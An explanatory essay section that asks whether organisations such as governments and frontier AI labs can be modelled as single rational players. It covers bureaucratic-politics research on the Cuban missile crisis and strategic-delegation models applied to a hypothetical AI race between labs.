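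Arrow considered only rules that use rankings, because he thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. His theorem does not apply to the bargaining board, because the board's weighted sum takes account of how strongly each director feels.

Buchanan, who doubted that group decisions should be as orderly as one person's, criticised Arrow for requiring a group to rank its options consistently. Arrow replied that a consistent ranking makes the group's choice independent of the path by which it is reached. If the path affects the choice, an analyst trying to predict a rival organisation needs to know its procedures as well as what everyone in it wants.

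### A boss who cannot fully control the staff

A group can make inconsistent choices without voting. In *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, Jo (2010) models an agency in which a subordinate makes an initial choice and a boss can change it, but changing it takes time and effort.

Suppose that the head of a lab wants six months of testing before a release and her engineers want none. She loses 1 point for each month short of six, and 4 points if she overrides the engineers. If the options are no testing and three months, the engineers choose none, and she lets it stand because overriding them would gain her only 3 points. If the options are three months and six, they choose three, and she lets it stand for the same reason. But if the options are none and six, overriding them would gain her 6 points, so she insists on six. The lab therefore chooses none over three, three over six,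 and six over none.

The lab's behaviour is still predictable. If any length of testing is possible, the engineers choose two months, the shortest period the head will tolerate. An analyst who saw this might model the lab as one player whose ideal is two months. That model would fail if a regulator or a rival narrowed the options to none or six months. The single player would normally choose none, which is closer to two, but the lab would choose six because the head won't accept less than two.

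Replacing the head may not change the outcome. If the engineers preferred three months, the result would be three months whether the head wanted one month or six, because overriding them would not be worth the trouble in either case. Jo therefore argues that neither the head's preferences nor an average of hers and the staff's can be treated as the preferences of the whole agency. To predict the outcome, an analyst needs to know what both sides want and how difficult it is for the head to override the staff.

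### Isolating one cause at a time

Modellers can assume that a group is unified to find out what would happen without internal division. Game Theory 101's *To model war, we first need to make assumptions…* sets aside conflicts between leaders and citizens because they exist alongside the problems its models examine. The political scientist James Fearon used this method in 1995 to argue that when two unified, rational states would both be better off with a settlement, they go to war only if they have private information, cannot trust each other's promises, or are fighting over something they cannot divide.

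Likewise, in the example race, two perfectly unified labs with an L of 20 both go Fast, so a dangerous race does not require internal division. This defence of the unitary assumption does not depend on many competitors or a long record, and it holds for frontier AI as well as for war. But it does not show that internal conflicts, which the model omits, only worsen a race that would happen anyway. When both labs have an L of 60, a quarrel inside one could destroy the confidence that keeps them both Careful.

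Leaving out internal conflict also rules out some questions. Bendor and Moe (1985) make this criticism of a model by the economist Sam Peltzman that combines politicians and bureaucrats into one actor. The model cannot deal with political control, including oversight and budgeting, because it does not separate the politicians from the bureaucrats they control.

### One dominant leader

A group acts like one player if one person makes its decisions and the others carry them out. In *The War Trap* (1981), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (not the Bueno de Mesquita of the AGI race model) assumed that a single strong leader dominates the decision to go to war. He used countries' power and alliances to estimate what each could expect to gain by fighting another. He found that the countries that started wars had usually stood to gain.

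The fit does not show whether Bueno de Mesquita's assumptions were right. Wagner's *War and Expected-Utility Theory* (1984) argues that the theory does not follow from those assumptions, and that the version Bueno de Mesquita tested looks more like a theory he claimed to have discredited.

Bueno de Mesquita himself later put more weight on domestic politics. In *War and Reason* (1992), he and David Lalman compared two versions of a theory of conflict and found that history better fitted the version in which domestic politics also constrains leaders. In *Foreign Policy Analysis and Rational Choice Models*, he writes that equating the ruler's wishes with the national interest was reasonable for fairly centralised monarchies but is not for most modern governments. He also argues that theories of unitary states cannot explain why democracies rarely fight each other.

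The dominant-leader defence can apply to an AI company with a powerful founder, or to a state whose leader personally controls AI policy. It doesn't depend on competition or repetition. But the player is then the leader, not the organisation, so the model should use the leader's loss value. The defence fails if overruling staff would do the leader more harm than good, as it does for the head in Jo's model.

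### Judging the assumption by its predictions

The economist Milton Friedman argued that a theory should be judged by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. For example, we might predict how leaves grow on a tree by treating each leaf as if it were seeking as much sunlight as possible. By the same reasoning, we can model a company as one player, despite its internal quarrels, if the model predicts what the company does. Sugden (1991) adds that if the predictions fail, we must look for a better theory, and that choices are consistent only relative to some theory. A lab that speeds up in spring and slows down in autumn may be inconsistent, or it may be responding sensibly to new evidence about danger, and we can't tell which from its speed alone.

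Anthony de Jasay defended his own model of the state as a single maximiser on similar grounds. According to Liberty Matters' *How Should the State be Modeled?*, he conceded that the model was unrealistic but thought it yielded more plausible conclusions than the alternative, a chaotic state that defied theory. The essay replies that theorists have a third option, which is to model individuals who compete to control the state under known rules and predict patterns in what they do. Jo's model supports this reply, since it predicts a single outcome from two people with conflicting aims.

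There is little evidence so far to support the "as if" argument for frontier AI. The argument depends on a record of successful predictions, but there have been few races, involving only a few labs, and no race for superintelligence has been completed. An analyst can test whether a model predicts release dates or spending on safety, but accurate predictions of these would not show that it predicts how a lab would act when it believed it was close to winning.

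### Selection by competition

Competition could make organisations behave like rational players even if nobody inside them thinks that way. Protevi (2016), in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*, summarises an argument for this that Satz and Ferejohn made in 1994. In a competitive market, unprofitable firms tend to disappear, so the survivors act as if they maximised profit, whoever manages them and whatever those managers believe. Satz and Ferejohn think rational choice theory is most credible when scarcity severely limits people's choices. Their other examples are political parties, which are easier to predict than individual voters, and peasants close to starvation, who avoid risk because one bad harvest could kill them.

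Unlike the peasants, a frontier lab with patient investors and years of funding can follow its founder's convictions, or lose money on an internal compromise, for a long time. It also has only a few competitors, so a better-run lab is unlikely to be there to replace it.

Competition also selects for speed much more effectively than for safety. Customers and investors can reward a faster lab many times before anyone builds a dangerous system. In the example race, a Fast lab beats a Careful one four times in five, so a market that rewarded only winning would fill up with labs that went Fast, even if most of their staff had an L of 90. But the market could not eliminate labs that misjudged the risk of a global disaster, because the first such disaster would harm the careful labs too. Competition might therefore justify modelling a lab as one player that wants to win, but not as one that judges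 the risk of catastrophe correctly.

The international relations scholar Kenneth Waltz argued similarly that states must look after themselves or suffer for it. But there are even fewer great powers than frontier labs, and they seldom disappear, so selection has had little chance to work on them. Formal versions of the theory have not done well either. Bueno de Mesquita discusses one that implied that any state able to turn a losing coalition into a winning one would never cease to exist, yet the Soviet Union and Austria-Hungary both disappeared.

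### Deliberation

In *How States Think* (2023), John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue that states are usually rational because their policies rest on credible theories and emerge from deliberation among policymakers. The deliberation has to allow open disagreement and end in a decision that the participants accept. Their argument doesn't depend on competitors eliminating irrational states. But policymakers have never dealt with superintelligence, so they have little experience to help them tell a credible theory of it from a bad one.

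There is some independent evidence that deliberation helps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian List and colleagues reported in 2013 that deliberation sometimes brings preferences closer to single-peaked.

The government with three factions could be modelled as one player if the hawks slightly changed their ranking. Suppose discussion persuades everyone that the main issue is how fast to go, with a sprint at one end, a pause at the other and a treaty in between. The hawks still want to sprint, but now rank a treaty above a pause because it would slow them down less. A treaty then beats both a sprint and a pause by two factions to one, and the government acts like a single player with the diplomats' preferences. If the discussion turns to whether the country could get out of a treaty, the hawks may go back to preferring a pause to a treaty, and the cycle would return.

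## What did research on bureaucratic politics establish?

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether one player's reasoning can explain the foreign policy of a divided government. Their main test case is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy blockaded the island, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles. Allison published a journal article on the crisis in 1969 and expanded it into a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971. Allison and Zelikow rewrote the book for a second edition in 1999, two years after the publication of transcripts of Kennedy's secret recordings of his crisis meetings.

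### Three models of one crisis

Allison compared three models. The rational actor model is the unitary assumption applied to a government. In the organisational model, a government is a loose collection of large organisations that follow established routines, and its leaders can choose only from what these organisations already know how to do. In 1914, the Tsar could order full mobilisation or none, because the Russian army had no routine for a partial one. In the bureaucratic politics model, officials with different jobs and aims bargain over what to do.

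The models give different accounts of why the Americans found the missiles on 14 October and not earlier. In the rational actor model, the government would have sent a spy plane over western Cuba once the evidence justified the risk of losing the plane. Allison's organisational account traces how the evidence moved through the government. An agent saw the rear of a missile on 12 September, but such reports took nine to twelve days to reach Washington. On 19 September, the intelligence chiefs concluded that the Soviets would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Officials decided on 4 October to fly over the area, and then the Air Force and the CIA argued over whose pilots should go. In the bargaining account, Kennedy had publicly denied that there were offensive missiles in Cuba, so few officials wanted to press the suspicions of the CIA's director, John McCone.

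CIA records released later show that bad weather also held up the flight after officials approved it on 9 October. The quarrel between the agencies therefore explains less of the ten-day delay than Allison thought, because a unified government would also have had to wait for the weather to clear.

The blockade is the decision that best fits the rational actor model. It showed firmness without an immediate attack, left the next move to Khrushchev, and took place where the US Navy was strongest. But Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba, and its manuals classed the missiles as mobile, so it proposed extensive bombing and would not guarantee that anything smaller would succeed. In the second week, officials learned that moving the missiles would take six days,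 and planners added a surgical strike to the options. Allison's bargaining account emphasises who was on each side. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, the president's brother Robert and the president's aide Theodore Sorensen backed a blockade, while most supporters of an air strike were people Kennedy trusted less.

During the blockade, Kennedy reportedly ordered the Navy to move its line closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time to think. Allison calculated from the location of the first boarding that the line had stayed about 500 miles out, and inferred that the Navy had resisted the order. Researchers who later used naval records disputed the claim that the Navy had defied the president.

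The record of how the crisis ended has also changed. On 27 October, Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. In 1969, Allison had described trading those missiles for the ones in Cuba as an option that the Americans considered and rejected. Most members of the committee advising the president did not know about the assurance. On this point, at least, the president and a few confidants settled policy without bargaining with the rest of the government.

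### Does an official's post determine her position?

The bargaining model, with what Allison added about routines, amounts to four premises:

- Officials' positions depend on their posts.
- They share power, so even a president has to bargain.
- The outcome is a compromise that nobody chose.
- What agencies do departs from what leaders decided.

Allison summed up the premise that officials' posts shape their positions with the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit." Morton Halperin, a political scientist who had worked in the Pentagon under McNamara, helped to develop this idea. Clayton's *Allison's Slow "Waltz" with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis* quotes a 1972 article in which Allison and Halperin argued that senior officials care mainly about the health of their organisation, which depends on its influence, its missions and the capabilities it needs to carry them out.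 Disputes over weapons fit this argument well. When Congress examined the B-36 bomber after the Second World War, an admiral called it a bad gamble, while the Secretary of the Air Force praised it.

Officials' views during the missile crisis matched their posts less closely. McNamara ran the department whose generals wanted to attack, yet he opposed an air strike. Sorensen had no agency to defend. The political scientist David Welch reviewed the evidence in 1992 and found little support for the claim that officials' posts reliably predict their preferences.

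Allison had already replied to this in his original article, where he wrote that officials also bring personalities, old commitments and debts to their jobs. He expected posts to predict positions best in disputes over budgets and procurement. Allowing for personal factors makes the premise more plausible but harder to test, because an analyst can attribute any failed prediction to them. In a fair test, the analyst would predict an official's position from her post before looking at what she said.

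The outlook that goes with a post can also change. Drezner (2000), in *Ideas, bureaucratic politics, and the crafting of foreign policy*, studied agencies founded to promote an idea. He suggests that they face a trade-off between surviving and thriving, and that agencies insulated from the rest of the bureaucracy survive more easily. An agency's founding purpose may therefore be a poor guide to what its head will argue for ten years later.

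### Does a president have to bargain?

In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), Krasner objected that presidents choose the heads of the large agencies, who therefore tend to share their values. A president who gives an issue time and attention can also make the bureaucracy produce alternatives. Robert Art added in 1973 that senior officials often share a view of the world. When the United States intervened in Korea and the Dominican Republic, for example, the main decision-makers agreed that force was necessary. Even disagreement among advisers can leave the president freer to choose.

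Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, treat the president's power as variable. A president who lacks enough support of his own may have to bargain with a subordinate who has strong support outside the executive branch, particularly in Congress. Subordinates may also know more than the president, but bargaining openly over what they know would alert him that something was wrong, so they would do better to choose quietly what he hears. Bendor and Hammond cite Wilfrid Kohl's 1975 study of foreign policy under President Nixon, which found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preferences about it.

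Kennedy gave the Cuban missile crisis his full attention, so it was a poor case for finding agencies that could force a president to act. It is also weak evidence about decisions that a president barely notices.

An argument among officials also does not show that they are bargaining, because people with the same goals can disagree about the facts. Suppose two officials advise a lab in the example race, and both have a loss value of 60. One thinks the rival is 70 per cent likely to be Careful and recommends Careful. The other puts the chance at 40 per cent and recommends Fast. Better intelligence about the rival could end their dispute, but it would not reconcile officials with loss values of 20 and 90. Bendor and Hammond think that much of the argument among Kennedy's advisers could have been about facts rather than goals. They concede that the two kinds of dispute are hard to tell apart,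 because an official whose goals differ from the president's has good reason to pretend that the dispute is only about means.

They also criticise Allison for saying little about hierarchy. An organisation's structure affects which disputes reach the top. In a study of the 1950 defence budget, Warner Schilling discussed a plan to put all the forces for an all-out war under one command. The Air Force and the Navy would still have argued over whether to launch nuclear weapons from land or sea, but they would have done so within that command. A reorganisation can therefore change policy without changing anyone's preferences, much as a committee chair can by changing the order of votes.

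### Are outcomes compromises that nobody chose?

Allison thought that when officials push for different policies, the result is usually one that none of them intended. Bendor and Hammond reply that the blockade of Cuba was the option Kennedy and his closest associates favoured by the time he chose it. He had changed his mind partly because of what the Air Force told him, but being persuaded by an adviser is different from bargaining with one.

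Halperin's book *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) gives a better example. In 1967, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and powerful senators wanted a large system to defend the country against Soviet missiles, and McNamara wanted none. In a speech that September, McNamara argued that a defence against the Soviet Union would be futile, then announced a small system against China that neither he nor his opponents had asked for.

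Krasner's objection still has some merit here, because President Johnson may have wanted this outcome. A small system let him avoid an open break with McNamara or the Chiefs, and made it harder for the Republicans to accuse him in the 1968 election of neglecting defence. The case is good evidence that disagreement inside the government affected the result, but weaker evidence that nobody chose it.

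### Do agencies carry out what leaders decide?

Allison's claim about execution rests on his view that organisations follow routines. He thought the best prediction of what an organisation will do tomorrow is roughly what it is doing today. Bendor and Hammond reply that simple rules can produce complicated behaviour. For example, a lab that starts out Careful and then copies its rival's last move could stay Careful for ever, race for ever or alternate, depending on its rival. To predict the lab's behaviour, we need to know what its rival will do as well as the lab's own rule.

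Organisations can also be more reliable than their parts. The Navy had several teams work independently on a key component of its Polaris missile. If n teams each succeed independently with probability p, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For three teams with a 60 per cent chance each, that is about 94 per cent.

Bendor and Hammond suspect that Allison was implicitly comparing agencies with a perfectly rational individual. Agencies look much better when compared with real people who had to invent every procedure on the spot. Kennedy could not have mounted a blockade without naval routines. Allison did acknowledge that routines improve average performance, and his narrower point, that they often suit unusual cases badly, still holds. The Air Force's first plan for Cuba is a good example.

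### A better rational actor

Bendor and Hammond argue that Allison never gave the rational actor model a fair test, though many readers concluded from his book that it could not explain the Cuban missile crisis. His rational actor seems to pursue one goal at a time, considers a single moment, faces no uncertainty, and barely thinks about how an opponent will respond. But a single rational government could have put missiles in Cuba to improve the nuclear balance, protect Cuba and gain prestige at once.

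The American government could also have been rational but badly informed. Allison's account gave the number of Soviet troops in Cuba as about 20,000, but there were about 40,000, and they had short-range nuclear weapons. A completely unified American government with the same intelligence would have underestimated the danger of an invasion just as badly.

Bendor and Hammond use a small game to show that rational players can behave erratically. The United States decides how closely to inspect Cuba, and the Soviet Union decides whether to install missiles. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

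| | Soviets install missiles | Soviets do not |
|---|---|---|
| Americans inspect closely | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Americans inspect casually | −1, 2 | 2, 0 |

If the Americans inspect closely, the Soviets do best not to install missiles. The Americans would then rather save the cost of close inspection, but once they stop inspecting closely, the Soviets want to install missiles. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so in equilibrium each side chooses at random. The Americans inspect closely half the time, and the Soviets install missiles with probability 0.6. Each government in this game is a single player, yet a historian who saw American inspections start and stop might blame a quarrel between agencies.

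These additions make the rational actor model more realistic but harder to refute. An analyst who can choose the actor's goals, beliefs and attitude to risk after seeing the decision can make almost any decision look rational.

### What a bureaucratic explanation has to show

Before a researcher attributes a decision to bureaucratic politics, she has to show that a coherent national goal would have predicted a different decision. Her evidence for that goal must come from outside the decision itself, and her prediction must account for what the government knew and how it expected its opponent to respond. She also has to show that the actual decision differed from the prediction in ways that match the interests of particular agencies, such as their budgets, missions or control over an activity. Otherwise, the difference might be due to a mistake, a routine or a leader's own ambitions.

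The choice of the blockade fails this test because Kennedy's goals and information are enough to explain it. The Air Force's first plan passes only half of the test. The plan was not what the president wanted, but an old contingency plan and a misleading manual entry can explain that without any agency gaining from it. The dispute over who should fly over Cuba is the strongest case. A government that wanted to know about the missiles had no reason to let its agencies spend days arguing over control of the flights, and both the Air Force and the CIA stood to gain from winning.

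The same test applies to AI policy. A government might subsidise its AI companies and also restrict what they can sell abroad because one agency wants growth and another wants control, or because it is acting as a single player that wants its companies ahead and its rival behind.

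## Does it pay to put an aggressive or a cautious manager in charge of a race?

An owner may deliberately choose a manager whose goals differ from her own, although such a difference is usually a problem for her. Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a player can gain by delegating a decision to an agent with different preferences, because the agent can make threats or promises that nobody would believe from the player herself. For example, a company that would lose money in a price war cannot deter a competitor by threatening one. The threat is more credible if its chief executive cares more about market share than profit. Economists call this strategic delegation. Voters can do something similar when they elect a hawkish leader to face a rival state.

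Suppose the owner has the same information and skill as the agent. If the rival's behaviour were fixed, she would gain nothing by delegating. Strategic delegation therefore benefits her only if it changes the rival's behaviour in her favour.

### Rewarding managers for sales

John Vickers worked out the standard example in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Steven Sklivas developed it further in 1987. Two firms make the same product and each decides how much to produce. Suppose each earns 10 − q₁ − q₂ on every unit it sells, where q₁ and q₂ are the two firms' outputs. To maximise profit, a firm subtracts its rival's output from 10 and produces half of the result. In equilibrium, each produces 3.33 and earns 11.1.

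Suppose one owner pays her manager for sales revenue as well as profit, and the other firm knows it. The manager gives less weight to costs, so he acts as if each unit were cheaper to make than it is. The best contract for the owner makes him act as if each unit cost 2.5 less. He produces 5, and the rival's best response is to cut its output to 2.5. The owner's profit rises to 12.5 and the rival's falls to 6.25.

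The other owner has the same motive to reward sales. When both do, each manager acts as if a unit cost 2 less than it does, so each firm produces 4 and earns only 8. If one owner went back to rewarding profit alone, her firm would earn even less, 7.1. The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma, although their customers benefit from the lower price.

The effect requires a small number of competitors. A monopolist has no rival to influence, and in a crowded market each firm is too small for the others to react to it. With ten firms in this market, managers would act as if each unit cost only 0.9 less to make than it really does. Frontier AI has few enough companies for the effect to matter.

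### Why the answer reverses when firms set prices

If firms choose prices instead of quantities, owners want less aggressive managers. A firm that expects its rival to charge more can charge more itself, so an owner gains if her manager is visibly reluctant to cut prices. Fershtman and Judd find that owners in this case penalise managers for higher sales.

Economists call two firms' choices strategic substitutes if each firm's best response to the other doing more is to do less, as with quantities here, and strategic complements if the best response is to do more, as with prices.

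*The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001) gives an example of both cases. Two firms sell similar products that cost nothing to make. Each firm's sales equal 1, minus its own price, plus half its rival's price. Each owner can add a share of the rival's profit to the manager's objective or subtract it. Owners add a third of the rival's profit when the firms set prices and subtract a fifth when they set quantities.

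| | Managers maximise profit | Owners choose the incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Firms set prices | Price 0.67, profit 0.444 | Price 0.75, profit 0.469 |
| Firms set quantities | Price 0.80, profit 0.480 | Price 0.75, profit 0.469 |

Delegating to managers makes price competition softer and quantity competition tougher, until both produce the same result. Miller and Pazgal show that this holds more generally if owners have enough control over their managers' incentives.

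### Managers who think they are ahead

An AI race is more like a contest than either kind of market, because the firms spend money before they know who will win. In *Commitment in R&D Tournaments via Strategic Delegation to Overoptimistic Managers*, Englmaier (2010) models two firms that invest in research to lower their costs, which also depend on luck. The firm with the lower cost takes the whole market, and its profit depends on the gap between their costs.

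Each manager gets a private benefit B from winning, such as a promotion. An overoptimistic manager believes his firm has a head start of k, although the firms are level. Extra research seems less worthwhile to him because it would change the result only if luck almost exactly cancelled his lead. He invests B × h(k), where h(k) measures how likely the rival's luck is to be better than his by k. h(k) is highest when k is zero, so the further ahead he thinks he is, the less he invests.

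Owners gain from this because managers who care only about winning spend too much. Suppose B is 1, investing an amount x costs x²/2, and luck can change each firm's cost by up to 0.5 in either direction, with every value equally likely. A realistic manager invests 1, which costs 0.5. Each owner's best choice is a manager who believes he is ahead by 0.5, because he invests only 0.5, which costs 0.125. Both firms therefore hire overoptimistic managers and avoid a wasteful race without any agreement.

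The best manager is most overoptimistic when luck matters moderately. If luck can change costs by up to 0.9 in either direction, the best manager imagines a lead of only 0.18, because even realistic managers see little point in investing heavily. If luck can change costs by no more than 0.1, the best imagined lead is also 0.18, because a small lead is enough to make a manager think he has nearly won.

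In Englmaier's model, a manager's overoptimism does not influence the rival, although Englmaier presents it as a commitment. Each manager's investment depends only on his own illusions, because he assumes that his rival shares them. An owner who ran the research herself would also invest 0.5. Overoptimism therefore corrects the manager's excessive desire to win, and it would do so even if the rival never learned whom the owner had hired. This could matter at an AI lab whose chief executive cares more about his place in history than its investors do.

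### Aggression that discourages the rival

In other contest models, an aggressive manager can make the rival give up. In Kräkel (2000), *Delegation and Strategic Compensation in Tournaments*, owners can tie their managers' pay to sales as well as profit before the managers compete for a prize. In one equilibrium, both managers maximise profit alone. There can also be equilibria in which one owner rewards sales and the other penalises them, even though the firms start out identical.

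For example, suppose the winner's sales are worth 2 and the loser's nothing, spending x on the contest costs x²/2, and luck can raise or lower each firm's performance by up to 1. Two profit-maximising managers would each spend 1 and earn 0.5. According to Kräkel's formulas, an unequal equilibrium also exists, in which the aggressive manager still spends 1 but the defensive one spends only 0.41. The aggressive firm wins three times in four and earns 1, while the other earns 0.41. The second owner does not switch to an aggressive manager, because one aggressive enough to outspend the first would earn her at most 0.29.

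Kräkel and Sliwka's *Strategic Delegation and Mergers in Oligopolistic Contests* (2002) studies a contest in which a firm's share of the market equals its share of total spending. If three firms compete for a market worth 90 and their managers maximise profit, each firm spends 20 and earns 10. If owners can reward sales, there is an equilibrium in which all three do, and each firm spends 24 and earns 6. With two firms, owners in this kind of equilibrium reward profit alone.

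Kräkel and Sliwka also find equilibria in which one owner pays her manager only for sales. Her manager treats spending as free, so the other firms drop out. In the market worth 90, he spends 67.5 and leaves his owner a profit of 22.5. No other owner copies her, because two managers who treated spending as free would try to outspend each other without limit.

Delegation can matter less when firms can copy each other's research. In Kräkel's *R&D spillovers and strategic delegation in oligopolistic contests* (2004), firms become very likely to reach a collusive outcome when each benefits as much as possible from the other's research. AI companies that quickly learn each other's methods may therefore gain less from their choice of manager than companies that can keep their methods secret.

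The losers in these contests waste their spending, but the winner's carelessness cannot harm them. Driving out a rival is much less attractive if the manager who does it might also cause a disaster.

### Confidence about winning and confidence about safety

Whether Englmaier's result supports putting an optimist in charge of an AI lab depends on what she is optimistic about. In the example race, a manager who is certain to win at either speed would get 100 by being Careful and 80 by going Fast, so a manager who wrongly believes she is certain to win is Careful. A manager who wrongly believes that going Fast is harmless goes Fast whatever the rival does, as long as her loss value, L, is below 100. This includes a manager with an L of 90, who would normally be Careful against any rival.

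Overconfidence about a firm's position can also make a manager more aggressive. *Our product is unique* (Buchen, Hartmann and Palermo, 2021) models managers who choose quantities and think their product is harder to replace than it is, so they worry less about the rival's output and produce more. This usually hurts both firms, as rewarding managers for sales does. But the firm with the better product can gain if the products are close substitutes. In one case that fits the paper's formulas, buyers will pay up to 10 per cent more for the better product, and the better firm's profit rises by about 5 per cent while its rival's falls by about a third.

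### Choosing a manager in the example race

Suppose the owners of both labs have an L of 20. If they choose the speeds themselves, both go Fast and get 48. Now let each owner hire a manager, whose L is common knowledge, to choose instead. As before, a manager with an L of 20 always goes Fast, one with 60 matches the rival, and one with 90 is always Careful. The table gives an owner's payoff, measured by her own L of 20.

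| Her manager | Rival's manager has L = 20 | Rival's manager has L = 60 | Rival's manager has L = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 20 | 48 | 48 | 68 |
| L = 60 | 48 | 60 or 48 | 60 |
| L = 90 | 32.8 | 60 | 60 |

If both owners hire managers with an L of 60, and each manager expects the other to be Careful, each owner gets 60 and the chance of disaster is zero. The owners are as reckless as before, but they do better because each has handed the decision to a manager who will be Careful as long as the rival manager is.

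If an owner visibly switches to an aggressive manager, the rival's manager sees the change and goes Fast too, so the owner's payoff falls from 60 to 48. A very cautious manager is also a poor choice. If an owner hires one with an L of 90, the rival's owner can hire an aggressive manager and get 68, leaving the first owner with 32.8. The best manager is cautious enough to cooperate but not so cautious that a rival can exploit her.

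One owner can hire a manager with an L of 60 without lowering her payoff. If the other owner keeps an aggressive manager, both labs still go Fast and the first owner still gets 48. The other owner can then raise both payoffs to 60 by hiring a similar manager.

This isn't guaranteed. If both owners keep aggressive managers, neither gains by changing hers alone, so both going Fast remains an equilibrium. Even two managers with an L of 60 will both go Fast if each expects the other to. Owners can reduce this second danger by choosing managers with an L of 70. Such a manager still goes Fast if she knows her rival will, but she is Careful if she thinks her rival is more than about 31 per cent likely to be Careful. For a manager with an L of 60, that threshold is 58 per cent.

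Speeds in the example race are strategic complements, because a rival going Fast always makes going Fast more attractive relative to being Careful. A different assumption about danger can reverse this. If the winner causes a disaster with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2 when both labs go Fast, then for someone with an L of 20, both going Fast is worth 30, less than the 32.8 from being Careful against a Fast rival. An owner who visibly hires a manager with an L of 10, who goes Fast whatever the rival does, can therefore get the rival to be Careful, which gives the owner 68. But if both owners hire such managers at the same time, each gets 30 and the chance of disaster is 0.5. Whether an owner gains from hiring an aggressive manager therefore depends on whether her rival would respond to a faster pace by speeding up or slowing down.

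### What the rival has to see and believe

Cautious managers keep both labs Careful only if each lab can see who is in charge of the other. Suppose an owner secretly tells her manager to go Fast, or replaces the manager with someone who will. If the rival's manager stays Careful, the owner gets 68 instead of 60. If the rival finds out before it chooses its own speed, the owner gets 48. Cheating is therefore unprofitable only if the rival is more than 40 per cent likely to find out in time.

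Secret changes are a general problem for these models. Kräkel and Sliwka assume that every manager sees all the contracts, and they warn that delegation might otherwise not work as a commitment. Fershtman and Judd give two reasons to think managers would know each other's incentives. Firms rarely change these contracts, so managers can learn about them from repeated competition, and each owner wants her manager's incentives to be known. The second reason is weaker in the example race, because an owner wants her rival to know that she has hired a cautious manager, but not that she has since told the manager to race.

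A manager's character is harder to change secretly than her contract, but a rival may find it harder to judge. Any candidate can say publicly that she would accept losing a race, so her record may be more convincing, for example if she has delayed a profitable product over a safety concern. But her record may not show what she would do when the stakes are much higher.

The owner must also be unable to take the decision back. If she can overrule the manager at the last moment, she will want to do so once the rival has committed to being Careful. A rival manager who thinks this likely enough will go Fast first, as she would if she expected a more reckless leader to take over the other lab. The power to dismiss a chief executive at short notice therefore makes it harder for investors to benefit from a cautious manager, even though it protects them from a bad one.

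A contract could in principle make an ambitious manager act as if her L were 60 by paying her 100 if her lab wins, 60 if the rival wins safely, and nothing after a disaster. However, Fershtman and Judd observe that rewarding a manager for a competitor's profits could be illegal, because it would help firms collude. A bonus for a competitor's win might raise the same objection. Englmaier suggests that owners who cannot use such contracts could choose a manager for her personality instead.

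All this assumes that the owners control the appointment. In Fershtman and Judd's model, many suitable managers are available, so the owner sets the terms. Few people could run a frontier AI lab, and conflicts over chief executives show that investors cannot always remove or replace the person in charge. Owners may also disagree about what kind of manager they want. If they do, using a single L for all of them only moves the unitary assumption from the company to its shareholders.

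### Do people delegate strategically?

Laboratory experiments give the theory mixed support. *Strategic delegation in experimental markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2004) reports an experiment in which 72 students in Berlin played owners and managers of competing firms for 15 "years". Each year, the owners chose whether to pay managers for profit alone or add a sales bonus, and the managers chose their output after everyone had seen the contracts. Theory predicted that owners would add the bonus, but they did so in only 16 to 27 per cent of cases, depending on how the experimenters matched the firms and how often managers chose output.

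Managers' behaviour explains much of this. When only one manager had the bonus, theory predicted that he would produce 28 units and his rival would cut back to 16. In fact, managers with the bonus produced fewer than 28, and their rivals produced much more than 16. Owners who paid for aggression therefore did not get the predicted cut in rivals' output, so the owners who rejected the bonus acted sensibly.

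In *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, Potters and Yang (2019) tested both kinds of competition with 180 participants in the Netherlands. Each principal chose a weight between 0 and 2 that determined her agent's goals. A weight of 1 gave the agent the principal's goals. A higher weight made him want the other principal to do badly, and a lower one made him want that principal to do well. Each principal kept the same weight for three rounds, and all four players saw both weights before the agents chose.

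| Type of game | Predicted weight | Average weight chosen | Share of choices above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic substitutes | 1.4 | 1.38 | 74% |
| Strategic complements | 0.6 | 1.19 | about 60% |

With strategic substitutes, principals chose aggressive agents almost exactly as the theory predicts. With strategic complements, the theory predicts that principals will choose cooperative agents, but most chose competitive ones. Potters and Yang think this may be because agents cooperated more than predicted, so principals had no need to make them more cooperative.

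This is a reason to doubt the hopeful outcome in the example race, which also involves strategic complements. That outcome requires owners to choose managers less eager to win than themselves, and most principals in the experiment did the opposite. The agents' behaviour is more encouraging, since it suggests that people in charge may cooperate even when nobody chose them for being cooperative. But the participants were playing for money and could not cause a disaster, so their choices are weak evidence of how owners or managers would treat such a risk.

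Incentives may also matter less than the models assume. In the experiment in *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Duopolies with Endogenous Incentive Contracts*, output did not vary with the type of contract or its terms. The paper suggests that the theory neglects fairness. But Potters and Yang cite a 2016 experiment by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues in which principals did encourage aggression, by paying agents less when competitors earned more.

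There are few studies of real companies. Potters and Yang describe one by Kedia (2006), who found that executives' pay depended more on sales and less on profit in industries with strategic substitutes. Bloomfield (2018) found that revenue-based pay became more common in concentrated industries where firms compete on quantity, but only after a rule required companies to disclose executives' pay. The timing supports the theory, because a contract can influence rivals only if they can see it. Potters and Yang caution that both the contracts and the type of competition can be hard to classify, and that executives' pay may itself change how firms compete.

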